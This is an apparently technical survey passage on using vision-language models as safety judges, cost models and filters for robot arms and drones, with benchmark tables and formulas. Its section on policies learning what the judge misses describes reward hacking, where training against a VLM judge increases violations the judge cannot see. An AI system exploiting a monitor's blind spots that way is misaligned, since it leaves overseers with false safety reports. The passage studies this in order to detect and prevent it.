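Here $t$ is the age of the verdict and $k$ sets how fast the filter discounts it. Suppose the stopping distance is 3 cm plus $10p$ cm, with $q = 0.6$ and $k = 1$ per second. Just after the image of a scene with no hand, $p$ might be 0.1 and the distance 4 cm. The distance grows to 6 cm after half a second and 8.3 cm after two seconds, and it never exceeds 9 cm unless the judge reports a hand. This growth happens even if the judge has stopped answering and no one has noticed.

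The same formula makes the distance *shrink* after a verdict of "hand", because $p$ then starts above $q$. That is hard to justify, since a slow judge doesn't make a person less likely to be there. It would be safer to keep the larger distance until a new image shows that the hand has gone. In both cases, the filter must measure the verdict's age from when the camera took the image. If it starts counting when the answer arrives, it treats a half-second-old verdict as new, and its stopping distance will be too short when the judge is slowest.

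## How often vision-language judges are right

Three tests from 2026 measured how accurately vision-language judges assess robot safety, using still images of a simulated arm, recordings of robots moving among people, and simulated kitchen tasks. The more accurate judges passed most safe scenes but missed at least two in five violations, and several judges missed nearly all of them.

### Eleven models on still images

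Tabbara and colleagues generated 5,000 runs in which a simulated arm moved food and dishes around a black book, a milk carton and a wine bottle. The robot policy π0.5 controlled the arm without any safeguard, and 88.6% of the runs contained a violation. The team drew 250 failure frames and 250 safe frames from these runs. Each judge received an outside view and a wrist-camera view side by side, with a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle".

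The labels came from simulator logs. A frame counted as a failure if the arm, something it held, or something it had pushed was touching the named object, or if that object had toppled.

| Model | Failures found | Safe frames passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 64.0% |
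| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% | 52.4% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 50.8% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% | 50.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

A judge that gave the same answer every time would score 50%, and the last four models did almost exactly that. RoboBrain2.0-32B found the most failures, but only by flagging almost two-thirds of the safe frames as well. With 250 frames per class, the recall figures are uncertain by about six points either way, so the top three models may be equally good at finding failures. Gemini stands out for its lower false-alarm rate.

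Newer models would probably do better. GPT-6 missed very few hazards in the test by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, but there it had to identify what could go wrong in a scene, whereas the judges here had to determine whether two objects were touching.

### Pairs, short clips and scene questions

Comparing two frames was no easier for the models. Tabbara and colleagues showed them 500 pairs of frames and asked which frame in each pair was safer. Both frames in a pair came from the same run. Half the pairs contained a failure and a safe frame. In the rest, both frames were safe and one had more clearance, or both were failures and one was worse. GPT-5.5 was right 65.2% of the time and Gemini 57.8%. Five models scored exactly 50.0%, the score a judge would get by always picking the first image. Fitting a cost function to such comparisons can average out random mistakes, but it can't remove a preference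 for the first or second image unless the judge compares each pair in both orders.

Short clips gave worse results than single frames. The team cut runs into windows of ten frames, about a second of video, and asked the models whether any frame contained a violation. Gemini again did best, with 54.7% accuracy. It flagged 37.6% of the windows with a failure and passed 92.0% of the safe ones. But 189 of the 276 windows contained a failure, so always answering "failure" would have scored 68.5%. One likely reason clips did worse is that a contact may be visible in only one or two of the ten frames.

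The team also asked which object the gripper was holding and which was closest to it. Gemini answered 74.2% and 73.0% of these questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 46.0% and 52.2% correctly. A judge that misidentifies the held object will have trouble deciding whether that object is touching the bottle. But GPT-5.5 found almost as many failures as Gemini, so these mistakes can't fully explain how well a judge detects failures.

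### Robots moving among people

In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) on 34,912 frames from an indoor dataset, a mobile robot made by PAL Robotics, and a robot in outdoor crowds. Each model received the last 2 to 32 camera frames, with or without odometry (the robot's measured motion) and LiDAR (laser distance) readings, and had to classify the current situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

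The highest accuracy was 73.37%, but always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%, because that share of the frames was safe. None of the 96 combinations of model, input and history length recognised more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames, a recall of 1.06%. With 32 camera frames and no other sensors, Qwen recognised 91.7% of safe frames, 30.9% of potentially unsafe ones and no unsafe ones.

Differing definitions may explain part of this. The labels were based mainly on distance. In the outdoor dataset, for example, a frame was unsafe if anything was closer than 0.5 m, and potentially unsafe if anything was between 0.5 and 1.2 m away. The prompt gave no distances and described an unsafe state as contact, extreme proximity or an unavoidable collision. "Potentially unsafe" would therefore be a reasonable answer for a person 45 cm away, even though the dataset's label would be "unsafe".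 But that wouldn't explain why Qwen also missed more than two-thirds of the potentially unsafe frames.

A judge with poor recall could still be useful if its confidence showed when to distrust it. A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely are right. Qwen came closest to this. Its confidence was higher on correct answers, with a correlation of 0.29 to 0.35 when it used camera frames alone. InternVL was more confident when it was wrong, with a correlation of about −0.5 when it used 26 or more camera frames. Even Qwen's result is of limited use because most frames are safe. A model that is confident whenever it answers "safe" will usually be right, but it will be just as confident about the unsafe frames it misses.

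Farooq and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers gave advance warning of 86 unsafe events. They counted the answer "potentially unsafe" as a warning. They considered a warning useful if it left enough time to react and brake, with a margin, but came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary.

| Model and input | Useful | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 camera frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
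| InternVL, 6 camera frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 frames and sensors | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, 32 frames and sensors | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

InternVL with six frames gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, or 97.67%, but a judge that warned constantly would cover all 86. InternVL may have come close to doing that, because with this input it classified only 54.3% of frames correctly, well below the score for always answering "safe". The best rate of useful warnings was 22.09%.

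### Trained judges in simulated kitchens

The models in the first two tests had not been trained for the job. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to train judges to detect dropped objects and collisions in kitchen pick-and-place tasks. They used 975 runs for training and held back 140. These runs came from recordings of people steering the robot and from edited versions of those recordings, for example with the gripper opening too early or an obstacle in the arm's path. A separate set of 249 runs came from a robot policy, GR00T N1.5, acting on its own. Human annotators labelled 166 of these as safe.

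Kim and colleagues reported accuracy and F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The next table shows how many violations each judge found and how many safe runs it flagged, calculated from those scores and the size of each class.

| Judge | Recall, held-back runs | False alarms, held-back runs | Recall, policy's runs | False alarms, policy's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 61% | 32% | 51% | 18% |
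| GPT-5-mini, untrained | 55% | 28% | 52% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 61% | 14% | 51% | 13% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, untrained | 59% | 32% | 46% | 17% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, fine-tuned | 59% | 0% | 51% | 17% |

Fine-tuning improved Qwen, which had previously called every run safe. On the held-back runs, LLaVA found 38 of the 64 violations both before and after fine-tuning, but its false alarms fell from 24 to none. That gain disappeared on the policy's runs, probably because LLaVA had learned what a normal human-steered demonstration looks like, which helps much less when a policy moves the arm in its own way. Each fine-tuned judge found 42 of the policy's 83 unsafe runs, as did GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

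The test was also easier than real use. Each judge received one large image made up of frames from four cameras, and for unsafe runs the software chose frames around the moment when the danger began. A robot in real use would not be given that moment. The choice of frames also made it easier to locate the start of the danger. The fine-tuned LLaVA named the right column among its top guesses in nearly all of the policy's runs, but guessing near the middle would already have been a good strategy.

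### What the errors do to a cost

The effect on a constraint follows from three rates. Let $p$ be the share of steps that truly violate the rule, $r$ the judge's failure recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of steps that the judge flags is then

$$q = rp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose a robot breaks its rule in 2% of steps, and the judge has Gemini's rates from the still images, $r = 0.564$ and $f = 0.048$. The judge then flags $0.564 \times 0.02 + 0.048 \times 0.98 = 5.8\%$ of steps. True violations account for 1.1 percentage points of that, so about 19% of the flags are correct. A 300-step episode with no violations still has an expected cost of $300 \times 0.048 = 14.4$.

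An episode with $v$ violating steps has an expected judged cost of $14.4 + 0.516v$. The next table shows how many actual violations a budget on the judged cost allows.

| Budget on judged cost | Violating steps allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | Impossible to meet |
| 15 | 1 |
| 25 | 21 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 69 |

Budgets below about 30 are stricter than intended, and those above it are looser. A designer who wants to allow five violating steps could correct for this by setting the budget to $14.4 + 0.516 \times 5 = 17$. But the 4.8% false-alarm rate comes from 12 errors in 250 safe frames, and the true rate could plausibly be between 2.8% and 8.2%. The cost of a perfectly safe episode could therefore be from about 8 to 25, while the five violations add only 2.6.

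### Recovering the true violation rate

Solving the same equation for $p$ gives an estimate of the true rate from the judged one:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

With $q = 0.0583$, this returns the original 2%. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade text. To use it, someone labels a sample by hand, measures $r$ and $f$ on that sample, and corrects the judged rate on the rest of the data.

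*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when $r - f$ is small, that is, when the judge is barely better than guessing. For Gemini the difference is 0.516, so an error of one percentage point in $q$ shifts the estimate by about two points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B it is 0.048, and the same error shifts the estimate by 21 points.

The correction can also produce impossible estimates when violation rates are low. If the judge flags 4% of steps and $f$ is 4.8%, the estimated violation rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. On a robot, this could turn a slightly wrong value of $f$ into a report of no violations. A judge that flags nothing is no more reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge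 of customer-service-style agents that caught roughly a fifth of the known defect patterns, and concluded that a judged rate near zero gives no information about the true rate without independent human labels.

### When the policy learns what the judge misses

The correction assumes that $r$ and $f$ stay constant, but training a policy against the judge can easily change them. Recall is an average over different kinds of violation, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose, in another invented example, that the judge catches 90% of toppled bottles but only 22.8% of light contacts hidden behind the gripper. If the two are equally common, its overall recall is 56.4%. Training lowers the judged cost, and the easiest way for the policy to do that may be to stop toppling bottles and brush against them more often.

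| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a toppled bottle | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Steps with a hidden contact | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| True violation rate | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Judged rate | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Corrected estimate | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The robot breaks its rule 50% more often than before, yet the judged rate falls and the corrected estimate falls even further. The judge's recall has dropped because the mix of violations is different, even though the judge itself is the same.

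*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of shift with rewards instead of costs. A policy was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a vision-language model that rates a run from eight images. Success rose from 17% to 27%, but runs in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead also rose, from 14% to 25%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion, success rose at least as much and wrong-drawer runs barely changed.

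The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. A successful run outscored a failed one 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer failure. Most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise, which raised the overall figure.

A formula explains why both outcomes grew. If training rewards high scores but penalises straying from the initial policy, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each run $\tau$ by a factor that grows with its score $R$:

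$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. In the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Under two invented simplifications, that every run has the average score of its type and that $\beta$ is 0.5, successes would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer runs to 23%, not far from the actual results. A bad outcome can spread by outscoring the runs it replaces, even if good outcomes score higher. The same should hold for a cost, since a violation that the judge misses incurs no penalty and may well be quicker than the safe route.

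The effect also appeared on a real arm, where wrong-drawer runs made up 8% of trials before either kind of training, 10% after training with the simulator's record and 24% after training with Robometer. Similarly, in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a VLM's scores for an assembly task collected increasing reward without ever completing the task. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that rewarding the wrong behaviour hurt learning more than failing to reward the right one. In a cost, missing a violation corresponds to rewarding the wrong behaviour.

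Luo and colleagues' rule can serve as a check before training. Someone runs the initial policy repeatedly, labels the outcomes and compares the judge's average score for each. If the bad outcome scores higher than the runs it would replace, training will probably make it more common. The check was right in all nine of the team's studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. It needed 120 to 512 runs, compared with the 5,040 used to train a policy once.

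They also found a fix that works in simulators. After each run, the software put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer runs rose only from 14% to 16%. A safety judge would need a different fix, because resetting the objects would hide, for example, a bottle that the robot had knocked over. The obvious safeguard is to keep labelling fresh samples of the policy's behaviour during training and to measure $r$ and $f$ again each time.

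### Hidden contact and camera views

Many safety rules depend on contact, which judges are worst at detecting. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts at robot tasks from 14 sources. The models judged whether each attempt had succeeded, not whether the robot had been safe, but the visual problem is similar. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% accuracy across successes and failures. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its socket, no model exceeded 60%, where chance is 50%.

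*RoboReward* (2026) describes a similar mistake by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave the highest score to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of lying on it. Tabbara and colleagues saw the problem in their filter. In the outside camera's image, the arm and a bottle behind it can overlap whether or not they touch, and the wrist camera shows little of the arm.

Another camera at the right angle should help in such cases, but there is little evidence for this. Kim and colleagues' judges had four views and still missed about half of the policy's unsafe runs. Tabbara and colleagues recorded six views of every run but gave the judges only two, so researchers could use their dataset to measure how much the other four help.

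Enlarging the relevant part of the image has better support. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash draw a box around the region that would settle the outcome, then judge the cropped video. The average score rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and on the assembly tasks the score rose only from 57% to 59%. A few dozen pixels may not show whether a peg is fully in its hole, but a force sensor in the wrist might.

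### Robot state as text

Software can also add sensor readings to the prompt. When Farooq and colleagues gave Qwen odometry and LiDAR data along with 32 camera frames, its recall of potentially unsafe frames rose from 31% to 50%, but its overall accuracy fell slightly. Only 15 of 96 comparisons between camera-only and combined input showed a significant difference, and some of those favoured the camera alone.

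Recall of unsafe frames stayed near zero even when the extra data in the prompt included the distance to obstacles. For the PAL robot, the labels came from the laser scanner. Simply comparing the laser distance with 0.35 m would have found nearly all the unsafe frames that the models missed.

### Judges that always give the same answer

Some judges hardly respond to the image. Qwen3-VL-8B labelled every frame safe in the eleven-model test and every run safe in the kitchens. The prompt can't be the only cause, since other models did much better with the same one. Navasardyan and colleagues found a milder form of this bias in stronger models, which tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. More reasoning didn't help, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Two of the specialised failure detectors had the opposite bias and answered "failure" to almost everything.

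A designer can sometimes correct a judge's bias by asking it for a probability instead of a yes or no. *WAtcher* (2026), for example, counts a hazard probability of at least 0.5 as a detection. Lowering that threshold would catch more hazards but raise more false alarms. Changing the threshold only helps if the judge gives higher probabilities for dangerous scenes than for safe ones, and a designer can check this with a few dozen labelled frames.

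Stronger models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *MotorMind* (2026), a general VLM controls a robot arm and checks its own results. With GPT-6 Sol, the system reached an average success rate of 83.3%. Its failures came mostly from misjudging where things were and from declaring a task complete too soon.

### Voting and fine-tuning

Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. In *FailBench*, two models' errors overlapped by only 28% on average, but a majority vote of the best three models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much. The vote scored 55% on the assembly tasks.

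Flagging a frame when any judge flags it may make more sense for a safety rule. Two judges with Gemini's error rates and independent mistakes would together catch 81% of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 9.4%. Real judges would catch fewer, because a contact hidden from one is usually hidden from the other. The extra false alarms would raise the cost of a perfectly safe 300-step episode from 14.4 to about 28.

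Fine-tuning has the most uneven record. It made Qwen3-VL-8B a useful judge in the kitchens, but the specialised detectors in *FailBench* did worse than every general model except the smallest. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare a specialist with the model it was built from in five cases, and the original did better in all five. Most failure datasets come from one laboratory with one type of robot, and people often stage the failures, so a model can learn the signs of staging. Training on the policy's own runs would avoid this, but someone has to label them, and near misses deserve as much attention as obvious accidents. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. For a rule about a blade, the equivalent would be pairs of images that differ only in whether the gripper holds the knife by its handle or its edge.

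## Compressing slow judgments into fast cost models

A robot arm that receives 20 commands a second leaves 50 milliseconds to check each one, far less than a large model needs. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) timed several models for use on a drone. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step, long enough for the arm to carry out about 380 commands. A small model that only turned text into a vector took 28 milliseconds. Newer large models are probably quicker, but one that reasons before answering still needs seconds.

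The usual solution is distillation. A large model (the teacher) labels examples in advance, and a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the labels. The student can then supply a cost at every training step or run inside a safety filter.

### From slow labels to a fast network

For the rule "never touch the bottle", with a VLM judge as the teacher, the procedure is:

1. Run the policy and save camera frames, including plenty of near misses.
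2. Have the teacher label them. With 50 calls in parallel at 3 seconds each, 20,000 frames take 20 minutes.
3. Label a random sample by hand, without looking at the teacher's answers, to measure its failure recall and false-alarm rate and correct its mistakes.
4. Pass every frame through a pretrained vision network, and train a small network to turn the resulting vector into a score between 0 and 1.
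5. Choose the score that counts as a violation, using hand-labelled frames that the student hasn't trained on.
6. Train the policy against the student for a while, then test the student on hand-labelled frames from the new policy.
7. Relabel the kinds of frame it got wrong, add them to the training set, and repeat from step 4.

For step 5, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, used conformal prediction, a statistical method that can guarantee a minimum recall. Applied to the student, it takes $N$ frames with true violations, sorts their scores from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold at the score in position

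$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$$

A new violation reaches the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 labelled violations and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th highest score, and the student should catch at least 90% of new violations. Guaranteeing 99% requires at least 99 labelled violations. With exactly 99, the threshold is the lowest score.

The guarantee holds only if new violations resemble the ones used for calibration, which is why the test on the current policy's frames matters. It does not limit false alarms. If the teacher labeled the calibration frames, the 90% is a share of the violations that the teacher would flag, not of all true violations. The best judge in the eleven-model test found 56.4% of true violations, so a student calibrated on its labels might catch only about half of the true violations.

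### What the student inherits

A student can be more accurate than its teacher if the teacher's errors are random. Suppose a teacher flags 56% of violations and 5% of safe frames, and within each group, the frames it flags are random. A student with enough examples learns the average label for each kind of frame, so it outputs about 0.56 for violations and 0.05 for safe frames. Any threshold between those values perfectly separates violations from safe frames.

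Systematic errors don't average out. In the invented example below, the teacher never flags contact hidden behind the gripper. Its other errors are random, and the student can tell the three kinds of frame apart.

| Kind of frame | Number | Flagged by teacher | Student's score | Flagged by student at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible contact | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 600 |
| Contact hidden behind gripper | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
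| No contact | 9,000 | 450 | 0.05 | 0 |

The student's recall is 60%, compared with the teacher's 54%, and it raises no false alarms. But both models miss all 400 frames with hidden contact, so comparing them wouldn't reveal these errors. They disagree on 510 other frames, and the student is right on all of them.

Correcting a few labels doesn't fix the problem either. A random sample of 500 frames would contain about 20 hidden contacts. Correcting those 20 and leaving the other 380 raises the average label for a hidden contact from 0 to 0.05, far below the threshold. The sample is more useful for diagnosis. From 20 misses that all have the gripper in front of the bottle, the designer can identify when the teacher fails, then replace its labels on all such frames with readings from a contact sensor or a simulator.

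Sometimes an image doesn't show whether a violation occurred. Suppose the gripper hides the bottle in 2,000 frames, of which 400 are contacts and 1,600 are safe, and the two kinds look the same. Even with perfect labels, the student can only learn that 400 of the 2,000 are violations, so it gives every frame a score of 0.2. Any threshold either misses all the contacts or flags all the safe frames. Using the score itself as the cost gives the correct total, 2,000 × 0.2 = 400, but only until the policy changes how often contact occurs in such frames.

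### Embeddings as a fast check

Two systems avoid training a student. They use large models for slow reasoning and compare text vectors, called embeddings, at run time. The system by Sinha and colleagues, called AESOP, keeps a store of embeddings that describe scenes from normal operation. When the drone is flying, an object detector lists what the camera sees, and a small model turns the list into a vector $e_t$. The anomaly score is

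$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \, \cos(e_i, e_t)$$

where the $e_i$ are the stored vectors. A scene that resembles something in the store gets a score near −1, and an unfamiliar scene gets a higher one. The threshold is the score that 95% of the normal scenes stay below when the software compares each with the others.

When the score exceeds the threshold, the system queries a large language model to classify the anomaly as dangerous or not. Until the answer arrives, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every prepared emergency site. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always reached the site that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning only after the alarm did so in 15%. The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, during which a drone flying at 2.5 m/s covers less than 4 metres. GPT-4's measured response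 time was 18.9 seconds, during which the drone would cover 47 metres.

Detecting objects and computing the embedding took 0.053 seconds in total, about 357 times faster than GPT-4. The next table shows how well several versions recognised unusual scenes in a driving simulator.

| Method | Unusual scenes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet text embeddings | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral text embeddings | 95% | 5% |
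| CLIP image embeddings | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4, text | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, image, step-by-step reasoning | 89% | 10% |

The fastest version, MPNet, took 0.028 seconds but wasn't the most accurate. Mistral took 0.32 seconds, too slow for 20 checks a second. Both received a correct list of objects instead of the detector's output. CLIP's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% when its stored images came from routes other than the test routes, because it treated new scenery as unusual. At ten checks a second, even a 5% rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average, though the alarms would probably come in clusters.

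AESOP's fast check also measures how unusual a scene is, not how dangerous. On the real drone, a harmless keyboard on the ground triggered the check, and the language model correctly let the landing continue. A missed danger would be harder to catch than this false alarm. If the stored scenes often show a cup above a laptop, the check will treat that as normal.

FORTRESS, a later system from an overlapping team, compares scenes with named dangers instead. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, had a large model list about ten ways things could go wrong in a given setting, such as "worker injury" or "high temperature". For each danger $\phi$, the cost at position $x$ is

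$$\theta_\phi(x) = \Delta_\phi - D(x, \phi)$$

$D$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the danger and a description of what is near $x$. The system sets the threshold $\Delta_\phi$ so that $D$ is above it for nearly all descriptions from known safe scenes. With invented numbers, if $\Delta_\phi$ is 0.60 for "worker injury", a ladder with $D = 0.66$ has a cost of −0.06 and is allowed, while a person on a ladder, with $D = 0.52$, has a cost of 0.08 and is not allowed. A motion planner then looks for the path with the lowest maximum cost.

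On the drone's computer, the check took 0.011 seconds and planning a path took 1.28 seconds. Listing the dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model, but that happened in advance. The team also tested the check on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction.

| Method | Hazards found | Safe scenes passed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% | 90% |
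| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 89% | 40% | 64% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 100% | 70% | 85% |

FORTRESS has the best average, but only with the right embedding model. Of the three embedding models, Qwen2 did best here but worst on made-up descriptions of boats and road vehicles, so nobody could have known in advance which to choose. The slow models also missed fewer hazards than FORTRESS, which may matter more for safety than the average.

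FORTRESS keeps only a list of phrases from the large model, so any gaps in that list remain. Asking the model for more dangers, up to 50, generally improved accuracy until it levelled off. Comparing scenes with the single word "safe" gave an average accuracy between 50% and 63%, barely better than guessing.

### A critic that looks ahead

A student trained on single frames has another weakness. It recognises a violation only once it has begun, which is too late for a filter. The language-conditioned filter by Tabbara and colleagues gets an earlier warning from a critic, a network that estimates how safe an action will turn out to be. Let $h(s_t)$ be the distance to the forbidden object minus a small margin, so that a negative value means a violation. Training moves the critic's output $Q(s_t, a_t)$ towards

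$$y_t = (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t) + \gamma \min\Bigl\{h(s_t),\; \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)\Bigr\}$$

The minimum takes the value at the worst moment on the path ahead, the maximum corresponds to taking the best available actions from the next step on, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. Suppose an arm is swinging towards a bottle so fast that it will hit the bottle three steps later even with the best braking. These are the resulting values in centimetres.

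| Step | Margin $h$ | Value with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.97 | −0.79 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.03 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A frame-by-frame judge would call the first three steps safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic already gives a negative value at step 1.

To condition the critic on a sentence, the team used the internal features of the robot policy π0.5. Its vision-language part processes both camera images, the rule and the arm's position together and produces 968 vectors. The software averages these into one vector and passes it to the critic with the proposed action. Because this vector depends on the rule, the critic can assign different values to the same scene under different rules. Averaging probably loses detail about where things are, but keeping all 968 vectors would have increased the stored training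 data from 0.8 GB to about 740 GB.

The following table compares one critic for all rules with a separate critic for each rule. All the filters used camera images, and each number comes from 50 scenes.

| Measure | No filter | One critic per rule | One critic for all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
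| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: right order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks: right order | 0% | 50% | 64% |

Sharing one critic seems to help most when the rules differ only in the object they name, as in stacking. The filters made wiping nearly useless because the arm tended to get stuck jittering in front of an obstacle.

The shared critic responds to the rule rather than avoiding every object. In scenes with one forbidden and one permitted object, the arm moving the block touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects the critic had never seen, such as a moka pot, it touched the permitted object in 60% of runs and the forbidden one in 52%. The critic barely distinguished between the two, which is a poor result for a filter meant to accept new rules.

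The stacking tests were used to check which words in the prompt the critic uses. With cylinders in new colours, the arm grasped them in the right order in 72% of runs when the prompt contained the correct word, "cylinder", and in 64% when it contained the wrong word, "cube". If these figures also come from 50 scenes each, the difference is four runs. When a cube and a cylinder had the same colour, so that only shape distinguished the target, the order was right in 62% of runs. Choosing between the two at random would succeed about half the time, so there is only weak evidence that the critic uses shape.

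All these critics learned from simulator distances because Tabbara and colleagues judged VLM labels too unreliable. The results therefore show how well a fast critic can perform with exact training labels, and a critic distilled from a VLM judge would probably do worse. Even with exact labels, hidden contact was the main reason the filter failed to prevent collisions.

The critic is fast enough, at least on a data-centre GPU. Processing the images and the rule takes 42 milliseconds, and running the critic itself takes less than half a millisecond. A filter that replaces an unsafe action with the one the critic rates best needs 43 milliseconds, which is within the 50-millisecond limit at 20 commands a second. But the experiments mostly used a version that changes the action less, by scoring up to 200 candidates and picking the safe one closest to the original. That takes about 220 milliseconds,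 and the simulator waited for it to finish.

### A picture instead of a sentence

*AnySafe* lets the user set a rule by showing the robot a picture of what must not happen. It extends the latent safety filters of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), which work inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Those filters learned to recognise hazards such as spilling the contents of a bag, but the hazards were fixed before training.

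Agrawal and colleagues trained one filter for many hazards by picking random images from the world model's training data and treating each in turn as the forbidden outcome. The margin $h$ in the recursion becomes the negative similarity between the current scene and that image. In a simulated driving task, measuring similarity with the world model's own vectors gave a balanced accuracy of only 75.5%. Adding a small network trained to judge similarity by the car's position raised this to 94.2%, close to the 96.5% of a filter built for one fixed hazard.

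In a test on a real arm, a person used a brush held by the robot to sweep chocolates across a table, and a picture showed where the chocolates must not go. The picture-based filter kept them outside the forbidden distance in more than 98% of recorded states. When the picture showed a spot between two regions that each had their own fixed filter, only the picture-based filter treated the spot as unsafe. Lowering $\alpha$ in the calibration from 0.1 to 0.01 made the robot keep a larger distance without retraining.

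A picture of a forbidden state doesn't specify which part of it is forbidden. A photo of a cup above a laptop could mean "no cups here" or "no liquids above electronics". AnySafe resolves this ambiguity in training by teaching its similarity network only from object positions, but labeling those positions takes work. AnySafe also handles only pictures like those in its training data. Its recall guarantee covers the similarity score but not the learned prediction of what happens next, which can also be wrong.

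### Contact predicted in imagined video

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy itself inside a world model that generates video. Before the model generates the next frames, a small network called the safety head takes the model's internal state and the next eight planned actions, and outputs the probability of contact at each of the eight steps. The labels came from simulated collisions in SafeLIBERO. For each of SafeLIBERO's four groups of tasks, the training data contained 750 runs with a collision and 750 without.

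From each start, the policy tries 16 sequences of actions in the imagined video. The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision still raises the cost of a long, otherwise safe sequence. A Lagrange multiplier weights this cost in training, with a budget of 0.2.

In the simulator, the resulting policy finished its task without a collision in 53% of runs, compared with 45% for SafeVLA's training method and 39% for the starting policy. With obstacles in positions not used in training, it tied with SafeVLA's method at just under 50%. Removing the safety head lowered safe success from 48% to 38% on the one task where the team tested this. On real robot arms, 70% of 50 runs were both safe and successful, compared with 36% for SafeVLA's method.

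Keeping the predicted cost within budget was easier than following the rule it represented. In one check, the predicted cost averaged 0.101, half the budget, but the trained policy still collided in about 27% of simulated runs, down from 36% for the starting policy. The head predicts only whether contact occurs, so a light touch and a hard blow count the same.

### Detecting danger and choosing an action

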